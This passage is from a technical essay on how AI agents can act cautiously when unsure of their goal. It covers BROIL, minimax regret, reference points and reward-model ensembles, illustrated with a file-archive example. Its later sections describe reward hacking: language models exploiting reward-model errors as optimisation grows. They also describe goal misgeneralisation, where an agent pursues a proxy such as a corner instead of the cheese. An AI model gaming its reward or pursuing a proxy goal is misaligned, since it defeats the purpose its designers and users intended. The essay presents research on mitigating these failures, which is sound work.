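The weight λ ranges from 0, where the rule is the tail average, to 1, where it is expected value. In the archive, with q at 10%, the agent chooses "wait" if λ is below about 0.21, "hedge" if it is between 0.21 and about 0.92, and "bold" above that. The mixture counts the value of 7 that "hedge" has under G1, which the tail average alone ignores.

Varying λ produces a trade-off curve. Moving from "bold" to "hedge" lowers the average by 1 and raises the tail average by 11. Moving from "hedge" to "wait" lowers the average by another 3.8 and raises the tail average by only 1. The curve shows a designer how much each further degree of caution lowers the average, but she still has to choose λ.

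When a policy involves many steps, the agent cannot list every policy in a table. Brown and colleagues instead find the best one with a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear and which standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are numbers u(s, a), each giving the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Under a sampled reward function Rᵢ, the policy's value is Rᵢᵀu, which is a weighted sum of these numbers. The numbers can't be negative, and they must satisfy

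Σₐ (I − γPₐᵀ)uᵃ = p₀

Here uᵃ lists the numbers for action a, Pₐ contains the probabilities of moving between states under that action, and p₀ the probabilities of starting in each state. The equation ensures that the agent is in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere.

The tail average also needs a linear form. Brown and colleagues use an equivalent definition:

T_q = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) · Σᵢ pᵢ · max(0, σ − Vᵢ)]

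The formula takes a cut-off σ and subtracts a penalty for each goal under which the value is below σ. For "hedge", with q at 40% and a cut-off of 5, only G3 falls short, by 4, so the result is 5 − (0.1 × 4)/0.4 = 4, the same tail average as before. Giving each shortfall its own variable makes the problem linear. In each state, the agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to u(s, a), so its policy may be random. A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes to solve on a laptop.

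#### The factory and the ambiguous demonstration

Brown and colleagues first applied BROIL to a standard problem in which a factory must decide when to replace the parts of a machine that ages through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is cheap on average but carries a small chance of a very high cost, and that chance grows as the machine ages. The agent had no demonstrations, only a prior over the costs. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and defined the tail as the worst 1%, or 20 functions.

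With λ = 1, the agent never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Policies between these extremes gave up a little average value for a large improvement in the tail. But the researchers built the long tail of costs into their prior, so the example shows that the method works as intended, but not how often such a trade-off is available.

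In the second case, the agent saw a single demonstration in a grid of white and red squares with unknown costs. The demonstrator headed for the exit and showed some preference for white, but never visited the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red squares. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and defined the tail as the worst 5%. They compared BROIL with two older methods, LPAL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. LPAL is a maximin method that protects against the reward function under which the agent does worst compared with the demonstrator. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning trains the agent to match the demonstrator's average features while otherwise acting as randomly as possible.

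Brown and colleagues ran BROIL in two forms, one using the value of each policy and the other using that value minus the demonstrator's. At λ = 0, the first form took a short cut through one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a long detour crosses many of them. The second form avoided red entirely, since the demonstrator had never entered it. LPAL also avoided red, but its attempt to reproduce the demonstrator's mixture of squares made it wander, and it often took a long time to leave. The maximum-entropy agent sometimes crossed red squares and sometimes moved away from the exit.

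BROIL beat both methods on average and tail performance. But the comparison favoured BROIL, because the researchers scored every policy on the posterior BROIL had optimised for and never on a known true reward function. The comparison still shows a weakness of LPAL, which ignores how likely each reward function is, so its worst case can be a function that contradicts the demonstration.

#### Scaling up with policy gradients

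The linear program requires a finite list of states and known probabilities of moving between them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their agent runs its current policy, scores the results under every sampled reward function, and identifies the functions in the tail. It then adjusts the policy slightly, with extra weight on improving under those functions. This takes more computation than ordinary training but no additional runs.

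One of their tests used a simulated robot that was meant to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It learned from only three comparisons between demonstrations. A robot that maximised the posterior mean reward collected 1.6 pieces per run on average, while one that used the BROIL objective with the same posterior collected 8.4 and spent less time in the border. The mean reward function valued standing in the white area about as much as collecting rubbish, so the first robot gained little by collecting. Many of the sampled functions penalised standing in the white area, and collecting rubbish scored better under those.

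In this test, caution about the goal made the robot more useful as well as safer. But Javed and colleagues reported the result for λ = 0.8, the best value they tried. An agent that doesn't know the true goal cannot choose λ this way, because it cannot check its true performance. Training was also sometimes unstable when λ was close to zero. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 was worse than the policy for λ = 0.2, even in the tail.

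### Soft maximin

A related approach changes the values before adding them up. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, consider agents with several objectives that all matter, such as the values of different people, instead of several candidates for one true goal. Their functions reduce the importance of further gains on an objective that is already doing well and magnify losses. The simplest one is

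f(x) = 1 − exp(−cx)

where c sets the scale. The agent adds up f(x) over the objectives and chooses the action with the highest total. If the columns of the archive table are three objectives and c = 1, "hedge" scores 2.62, "wait" 2.59 and "bold" about −22,000. If c = 2, "wait" beats "hedge" by 2.94 to 2.86. As c grows, the rule approaches maximin, so measuring every value in units half as large is enough to change the choice.

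Smith and colleagues' best function grows logarithmically above zero, so that large gains still add value, and falls exponentially below it. In four small grid environments, where agents had to finish a task without doing damage such as dropping bottles, they compared it with an earlier method based on a fixed threshold. After training, the new function did about as well as the threshold method. Results during training were mixed. On the original reward scales, the new function scored 6.5 against the threshold method's 1.8 in an environment with breakable bottles, but −10.3 against 10.8 in one where the agent had to push a box without trapping it in a corner. When the researchers applied the function to each reward as it arrived, instead of to the agent's estimates of total reward, the advantage with breakable bottles disappeared.

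### Reward posteriors in larger systems

All these methods depend on the quality of the posterior, which was long difficult to compute outside small environments. Older techniques repeatedly propose a reward function, solve the planning problem for it, and check how well it explains the demonstrations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning by learning a distribution over Q\* instead, the action values in Ramachandran and Amir's formula. Calculating rewards from Q\* takes one step:

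R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ · E[maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state. Their method, QVIRL, learned from demonstrations of landing a simulated spacecraft, driving on a simulated motorway, and playing two Atari games from the raw pixels.

They tested cautious planning only in 100 random grids of 64 squares each. The table below compares policies for the posterior mean with policies for the worst 10%. It covers both QVIRL and ValueWalk, which is slower but samples the posterior more accurately. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward function. Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk's posterior to calculate the last two columns.

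| Posterior and objective | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the more accurate posterior, cautious planning lowered average performance by 4.4 points and raised performance in the tail by 2.2. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the tail by 0.7, a gain well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean. This is a problem for any cautious rule, because the rule relies on the tail, which an approximation is most likely to get wrong.

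The best policy for the true reward function scored −4.1 in the worst 10%, because it crossed squares that the demonstrations revealed little about. A cautious agent would have rejected it, much as the robot in Lavaland would avoid a pot of gold.

Work on language models has used reward posteriors mainly to check what a model has learned. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of a model trained to be less toxic with those of the original model, and inferred a posterior over the reward functions that could explain the difference. They narrowed this posterior over several rounds of evidence and used the remaining uncertainty to flag prompts for which the inferred reward was unreliable. When they retrained the original model on the posterior mean, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward, but using the mean does not make the model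 cautious about the remaining uncertainty.

Recent work on reward hacking still plans for the worst case, but often without sampling reward functions from a posterior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the worst reward function among those that correlate with the proxy. It derives a formula for that function, so training doesn't depend on sampling it. The resulting policies had better worst-case performance than earlier methods in several environments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a milder approach that reduces the reward during training wherever the agent is unsure of its estimates or of people's preferences.

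## Making goals comparable: reference points, units and regret

The archive table puts three goals on a single scale, but the manager's past deletions do not determine that scale. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. A perfectly rational manager would therefore behave the same way if G3 gave the three actions −1, 0.1 and 0.2 instead of the values in the table. Somebody chose the zero and unit for each candidate goal, and changing them may change the result of a rule that compares values across goals.

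### Reference points

The choice of zero for each goal doesn't affect how expected value ranks actions. Adding 100 to every value under G3, for example, raises every action's average by the same amount. The same shift can change the ranking under maximin, which compares only each action's lowest value across the goals.

A reference point is the behaviour or outcome that is worth zero under every candidate goal. To make "hedge" the reference point in the archive, the designer subtracts 7 from every value under G1, 5 under G2 and 1 under G3. The table below gives the worst value of each action for three reference points.

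| Reference point | "bold" | "hedge" | "wait" | Maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" | −12 | −1 | 0 | "wait" |
| "hedge" | −11 | 0 | −5 | "hedge" |
| "bold" | 0 | −3 | −8 | "bold" |

Maximin chooses the reference point unless another action is better under every sampled reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why in the appendix to "Inverse Reward Design". The reference point is always worth zero, so any action worth less than zero under even one reward function has a lower worst value. In the original archive table, "wait" is worth 2 under every goal, so it was already acting as the reference point, and maximin chose it only for that reason.

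Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this sensitivity undesirable, because the zero of a reward function is usually arbitrary, and they tried three ways of fixing it. One gives the robot's initial state a value of zero, so that the robot tends to stay where it is when the sampled reward functions disagree strongly. Another gives zero to the average behaviour that the proxy produced in the training environment, so that the robot falls back on something like what it did there. The last subtracts a measure of how much reward is available overall:

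cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ

The integral runs over every possible path ξ, and the best paths contribute most to it. If we use the three archive actions in place of the paths, cᵢ is about 10.05 for G1, 6.33 for G2 and 2.31 for G3, each slightly above the best value in its column. After subtracting cᵢ, the worst values are −12.3 for "bold", −3.0 for "hedge" and −8.0 for "wait". These are close to the negatives of the actions' largest regrets, which are 12, 3 and 8, so maximin with this reference point behaves much like minimax regret.

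Training behaviour did best in their preliminary comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let a robot find a path on the new map that resembled a familiar one. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Training behaviour would be of little use to an agent whose new surroundings allowed nothing similar.

The tail average and BROIL also have this weakness. Brown and colleagues subtract the demonstrator's value from each policy's, which makes her behaviour the reference point. If the demonstrator's policy in the archive were "hedge", the tail average over the worst 10% would be −11 for "bold", 0 for "hedge" and −5 for "wait", so the agent would switch from "wait" to "hedge".

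The subtraction changes which reward functions the agent guards against. In the grid of red and white squares, the demonstrator would also do badly under functions that heavily penalize white, so subtracting her value makes them matter less. This leaves the agent guarding mainly against functions under which red is much worse than white. Returns varied less across the posterior when the agent used absolute value, and followed the demonstrator's more closely when it used relative value.

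Brown and colleagues call the relative version "baseline regret". It compares a policy with the demonstrator's, whereas minimax regret compares it with the best policy for each goal. They cite reinforcement learning research that found comparison with a baseline more appropriate when a good one is available. If the manager deletes files carelessly, a policy that does no worse than she does may still perform badly.

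The reference point therefore determines what counts as no loss. Inaction can be a poor reference point, even though it seems the natural one, because leaving the archive alone harms the manager under G2 if it fills up tonight and new records fail to save. Minimax regret compares each action with the best available action for each goal, which may differ between goals. Adding 100 to every value under G3 also adds 100 to the best value under G3, so no regret changes.

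### Units

Regret does not solve the problem of units. Suppose the designer divides all the G3 values by ten, so that "bold" is worth −1, "hedge" 0.1 and "wait" 0.2. The regret of "bold" under G3 falls from 12 to 1.2. The largest regrets are now 1.2 for "bold", 3 for "hedge" and 8 for "wait", so minimax regret selects "bold" instead of "hedge". If the designer multiplies the original G3 values by some factor, the rule selects "bold" when the factor is below a quarter, "hedge" when it is between a quarter and 8, and "wait" when it is larger.

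Averaging also depends on units. Doubling every value under G3 changes the averaging rule's choice from "bold" to "hedge", which then scores 5.9 against 5.8. Maximin is less sensitive when the reference point is an available action, because rescaling a goal cannot turn a loss into a gain. For example, "hedge" is worse than "wait" under G3 in any units. But maximin is stable in this way because it does not weigh a loss under one goal against a gain under another, so the agent leaves the reference point only for an action that is no worse under any goal.

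The difficulty is severe when the agent considers every reward function that fits the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, observe that this set is unbounded. If a reward function explains the expert's behaviour, so does the same function multiplied by any positive number. In the archive example, no action is best under every goal, so each action has positive regret under at least one goal, and scaling up that goal's rewards makes the regret arbitrarily large. The largest regret is then infinite for all three actions and cannot be used to rank them.

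An earlier worst-case method by Lazzati and Metelli deals with this by considering only reward functions whose values all lie between −1 and 1. They now say it is unclear what bias this choice introduces compared with any other bounded set. They also show that averaging over these reward functions with equal weights isn't neutral, because it makes an expert more likely to demonstrate some policies than others.

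To fix this, they reshape the set so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share of it, then average over the part that fits the demonstrations. If the expert always acts optimally, the resulting mean reward function gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to the others in states the expert visited. In all other states, it gives every action 1/A, where A is the number of actions. In simulated grids of 100 squares where the controls worked in reverse, an agent with this reward function tried to replay the expert's actions. Reshaping the set removes one arbitrary bias, but it doesn't make the agent cautious. In a state the expert never reached, such as finding a folder of old letters, deleting the letters and keeping them would earn the same immediate reward.

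Some models of human error do fix a unit. In Ramachandran and Amir's formula, a person chooses more consistently when the actions differ more in value, and doubling the rewards changes the predicted choices in the same way as doubling α, the confidence in her ability to choose well. Once the designer sets α, the manager's consistency determines the scale of her rewards. However, the manager may choose consistently because she is attentive, which does not show how much an original matters to her compared with a gigabyte.

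#### Normalising the goals

Another approach is to stretch or shrink each goal until all of them satisfy a common standard. Range normalisation gives the best action for each goal a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. The ranges in the archive are 8, 4 and 12, and dividing the regrets by them gives:

| Action | G1 | G2 | G3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bold" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "hedge" | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.375 |
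| "wait" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Minimax regret chooses "hedge", and measuring G3 on a coarser scale beforehand no longer affects the result. Variance normalisation instead divides each goal's values by their standard deviation across the actions. The largest regrets are then 2.2 for "bold", 0.9 for "hedge" and 2.4 for "wait", so minimax regret again chooses "hedge".

Both methods make the units depend on the list of actions. Suppose the agent could also "overwrite" the old files with random data, which frees no space, spares the recent records and destroys every original. This action is worth 2, 2 and −100 under G1, G2 and G3. It is never better than "wait", and no sensible rule would choose it. But it stretches the range of G3 from 12 to 102, which makes the loss of the manager's letters relatively small, and the normalised regret of "bold" under G3 falls from 1 to 0.12. The largest regret of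 "hedge" is still 0.375, so minimax regret switches to "bold". Variance normalisation leads to the same switch.

The same problem arises in moral uncertainty, when a person is unsure which ethical theory is true. If one theory counts welfare and another counts violations of rights, she needs to know how much welfare matters as much as one violation before she can average over the theories. Some philosophers favour scaling the theories' values to have equal variance, arguing that this gives each theory equal influence. Others doubt that values in different theories can be compared at all.

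The archive agent may be better placed than the moral philosopher to compare candidate goals, because its goals all concern one person. If the manager's working time matters to her under every goal, the designer could rescale the goals so that an hour of it always has the same value. The agent could then ask how many hours she would spend to recover an original or to free a gigabyte. This works only if an hour is worth the same to her whichever goal is the true one.

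### Options that nobody takes

Even with fixed units, minimax regret can respond to an action that it never recommends. Suppose the agent discovers that it could "swap" files, by deleting all the old ones and filling the space with backup copies of recent records. This leaves no free space and destroys the originals, but it protects recent records extremely well. Let it be worth −10 under G1, 18 under G2 and −10 under G3. The regrets become:

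| Action | G1 | G2 | G3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bold" | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| "hedge" | 3 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| "wait" | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| "swap" | 20 | 0 | 12 | 20 |

Adding "swap" changes the rule's choice from "hedge" to "bold", even though "swap" has the largest regret in the table and neither "hedge" nor "bold" has changed.

Critics regard this as irrational, because a choice between two actions should not depend on a third that the agent rejects. The objection is also practical for an AI agent, which often generates its own options, so its choice could depend on how long it searched for them. Someone who could add options to its list might also steer its choice, even if it never took any of the added options.

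Defenders reply that the new option is relevant because regret measures what an action gives up. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider it an advantage that a policy is penalised under a reward function only if another policy does better under that same function. Before the agent discovered "swap", choosing "hedge" gave up at most 1 under G2. Now it gives up 13, and a manager who cares about recent records could fairly complain.

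But she could make almost the same complaint about "bold", because "swap" adds 12 to the regret of both actions under G2. The choice changes because G2 is now the worst goal for "hedge", and "bold" is better by 1 under G2. The large advantage of "hedge" under G3 no longer affects the result. The reply explains why the regrets rise, but it is less convincing as a reason to prefer "bold".

The problem is smaller when the agent plans over every policy its environment permits, as Regan and Boutilier's method does. The environment then determines the best achievable value for each goal, so a longer search cannot change it, although new software or a new permission can. A fixed benchmark such as the demonstrator's policy would remove the dependence on options entirely, but the designer would again have to justify the choice of reference point.

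### Computing minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier showed how to find a minimax-regret policy when the rewards are known only to satisfy certain constraints, such as an upper and lower bound for each action in each state. As in BROIL, a list of numbers u records how often the agent's policy takes each action in each state. If v is the same list for a rival policy and r a reward function, the problem is

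min over u of max over r and v of (rᵀv − rᵀu)

An imaginary adversary picks the reward function and the rival policy that make the agent's choice look worst, but it must keep the same reward function throughout. Solving the problem one step at a time, as some maximin methods do, would let the adversary choose new rewards at each step, which Regan and Boutilier consider too much power.

Their procedure alternates between two problems. A "master problem" finds the best policy against the adversary's moves found so far, and a "subproblem" finds the adversary's best reply to that policy. For the three original archive actions, starting from "bold", it runs as follows:

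1. The subproblem finds that "bold" does worst against "wait" under G3, with a regret of 12.
2. Considering only that reply, the master problem chooses "wait". The subproblem then finds a regret of 8 against "bold" under G1.
3. Considering both replies, the master problem chooses "hedge", whose larger regret is 3. The subproblem finds nothing worse than 3, so the procedure stops.

It never had to consider G2. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, too, a few replies were usually enough, but finding each one was slow because the subproblem needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. They could solve only small problems exactly. When they let these variables take fractional values, the computation became far faster and the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

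They also compared minimax regret with maximin in an agent that could ask yes-or-no questions about individual rewards. On 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, the agent that used regret both to plan and to choose its questions found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Its policies came much closer to the best value under the true reward function than those of the maximin agents. After the earliest questions, it also had better worst-case values, which maximin tries to maximise, because its questions were more informative. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources to servers, its questions covered 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, compared with 68% for the corresponding maximin agent.

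#### When the goals form a finite list

The computation is easier if the agent has a finite list of candidate goals, such as a sample from its reward posterior, and knows how its actions affect the environment. Grand-Clément shows that maximin is then a linear program. Minimax regret is one too. The agent first solves the planning problem for each goal separately to find its best value Vᵢ\*, and then finds the smallest δ for which some policy satisfies

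Vᵢ\* − Rᵢᵀu ≤ δ for every goal i

The solution may be a random policy. Grand-Clément gives an example for maximin with one state, two actions and two candidate reward functions, each of which rewards a different action. Always taking the same action could earn nothing, but choosing by coin toss guarantees half of the maximum reward in expectation. In the archive, choosing "bold" with probability 1/7 and "hedge" with probability 6/7 lowers the largest expected regret from 3 to about 2.57. A designer may not want this improvement, because it requires accepting a one-in-seven chance of "bold". The formula limits only the expected loss under each goal, so the manager could still lose the letters.

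These problems are much harder for an agent that is unsure of its environment as well as its goal. Grand-Clément proves that when both the rewards and the effects of actions are uncertain, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, let the agent prepare more than one policy. They assume that, shortly before acting, the agent learns which of several models is true and can then pick the most suitable of its policies. The models may differ in their rewards, the effects of actions, or both. Their example is a rescue team that trains for a few possible layouts of a disaster area because it cannot rehearse a plan for every one.

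In the archive, two prepared plans are enough to remove all regret. "Bold" is best under G1 and G2, and "wait" under G3, so the compromise plan, "hedge", is unnecessary. Across six kinds of test problem, Lutz and colleagues similarly found that going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, and in two kinds it eliminated regret.

They prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single policy, when policies may not randomise or remember earlier events. Their algorithm still proved its answer optimal within five minutes on nine of 13 test cases, compared with three for the only other exact method they tried. But all of this assumes that the agent learns the true goal in time. An archive agent, for example, could use a pair of plans only if the manager told it which goal was hers before it deleted anything irreplaceable.

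### Training by minimax regret

Researchers have also used minimax regret to choose an agent's training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Its main example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

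Here regret is measured against one true goal, and the worst case is taken over mazes instead of candidate goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal of reaching the corner is also optimal for the true goal. In a "distinguishing" maze, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than a constant C below the best possible value on the true goal. Distinguishing mazes make up a small share α of the training mazes and a larger share β of the mazes the agent encounters afterwards.

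Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly after training and fall short of the best true value by more than βC. This can happen because ignoring the cheese in a share α of mazes lowers the average reward by at most α, which is within the ε that training tolerates.

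The second theorem concerns training that minimises the largest expected regret over all possible mixtures of mazes. Any policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best true value after training, for any new mixture of mazes. A mouse that ignored the cheese would have high regret in distinguishing mazes, and the adversary could choose a mixture of only those mazes.

The proof relies on the mouse being able to see which maze it is in. A single policy can then do the best thing in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. An agent with several candidate goals can't see which one is true. In the archive, even the best random policy has a maximum regret of 2.57, so the theorem gives no comparable guarantee for value learning.

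Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated environments, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. In the first, the cheese was in a corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests and might learn to value the keys for themselves. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the right goal only when distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.

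The regret-based methods kept a store of mazes in which the mouse's estimated regret was high and trained on those more often. In the corner task, all of them succeeded when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest method also made small edits to stored mazes and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested.

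Training an agent to minimize regret requires that the agent or its trainers know what return is possible. Calculating the best possible return exactly requires a program that can already solve the task, so the more realistic versions estimated it from the highest return the mouse had achieved so far. In the key task, where a mouse seldom reaches a high return by chance, this estimate was misleading, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

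Maximin would have been a poor substitute for regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximise the worst-case value can still produce goal misgeneralisation if some mazes offer little reward to any policy. When a wall blocks off the cheese, every policy earns zero, so a maximin adversary can choose that maze and the mouse learns nothing from it. Every policy also has zero regret in such mazes, so the regret-based methods quickly dropped them.

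All these results assume a reliable reward for the true goal in the distinguishing mazes. The trainers need not know what the proxy is or which mazes will expose it, but once the adversary finds such a maze, the reward must favour the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases, and they leave to future work agents that treat the goal as uncertain in such cases. Their method corrects an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The designer in Lavaland, however, had a reward function that gave lava an arbitrary value, so adding maps with lava to the training would not have helped.

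## Pessimism in reward models for language models

Developers of language models rarely have a correct reward function to train on, because they can't write down what makes an answer good. Instead, they train a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Its scores are a single candidate goal, and a language model that maximises them can exploit their errors. Several reward models trained for the same task form an ensemble, which resembles a sample of candidate goals, so a developer can apply the same cautious rules to it as to the archive table.

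### How optimisation finds the errors

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to predict which one they prefer. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

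The comparisons depend only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point of each reward model is arbitrary, as it is for each archive goal.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original language model:

max over π of E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π gives the probabilities of the new model's answers, π₀ gives those of the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

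A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the language model as it is. The system samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

Both methods become riskier as optimisation gets stronger. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, and a longer search is more likely to find an answer that it badly overrates. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one in a hundred of the archive agent's deletion plans. A single plan then has a 1% chance of being overrated, but the chance that at least one of 500 plans is overrated is above 99%. Best-of-N will return an overrated plan if it outscores all the sound ones.

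Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised against a smaller model, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far the drift can safely go with a given amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the reward models they trained on its choices had 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

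√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the drift, measured by the KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. Collecting more data raises this limit very slowly. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the achievable gain by only about 12%.

### Three rules for an ensemble

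In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three rules for combining an ensemble's scores R₁, …, R_k into one. The table below applies these rules to the archive, assuming three reward models whose scores match the columns for G1, G2 and G3. An ensemble normally gives its members equal weight, so the posterior probabilities are not used.

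| Rule | Score | "bold" | "hedge" | "wait" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the Rᵢ | 2 | 4.3 | 2 | "hedge" |
| Minimum | lowest Rᵢ | −10 | 1 | 2 | "wait" |
| Mean minus λ × variance, λ = 0.1 | average, less a penalty for disagreement | −5.5 | 3.7 | 2 | "hedge" |
| Mean minus λ × variance, λ = 0.5 | the same, with a larger penalty | −35.3 | 1.2 | 2 | "wait" |

The mean is no more cautious here than it was for candidate goals. It favours "hedge" only because equal weights raise the influence of G3 from a tenth to a third. The minimum is maximin over the ensemble, so the members' scores need a common zero, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Under the variance rule, an answer can lose points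 because one member's score for it went up, which is the flaw described earlier for Liampas's robot.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one problem. Let p be the distribution of scores that the ensemble gives an answer. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays a cost that grows as Q moves away from p:

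min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This shifts weight towards the low scores. Substituting this Q into the problem gives the pessimistic score

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the penalty for moving away from p keeps the adversary close to p, and r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, these are only the first two terms of a longer series, and the variance rule drops the rest.

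The dropped terms can change the choice. With β = 1, the full formula gives −8.9 for "bold", 2.08 for "hedge" and 2 for "wait", so it chooses "hedge". The matching variance rule, with λ = 0.5, chooses "wait". It also gives "bold" a score of −35.3, although no member scores it below −10. Hahami and colleagues warn about such scores, because no way of weighting the members could justify a score below the lowest one. The full formula's score always lies between the minimum and the mean of the members' scores, and raising one member's score never lowers it. The full formula ranks the actions identically to Smith and colleagues' simplest soft-maximin function with c = 1/β, so it is equally sensitive to the units of the scores.

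A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. The typical relative error for k members is √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. With few members, the full formula tends to be too high, and a single low score can dominate it when β is small. For distributions with a long tail of extreme scores, they suggest the tail average instead.

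The derivation also has an optimistic version. Treating the choice of an answer as Bayesian inference, with no adversary, gives the same formula with its signs reversed, so uncertainty raises an answer's score above the mean. The caution therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty about the reward alone.

### What the members get wrong together

The first experiments with these rules used small models. Coste and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five reward models. The reward models in an ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In the main tests, each reward model had 44 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the comparisons. Coste and colleagues also reversed 25% of the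 gold model's choices in one version of the experiment, because human annotators often disagree.

Best-of-N chose from up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined as N grew under the minimum and variance rules, but it did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

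The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and variance rules reduced it, but they prevented it completely only when combined with a small drift penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The first two used comparisons made by people. They pretrained five networks on general text at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for every task and size.

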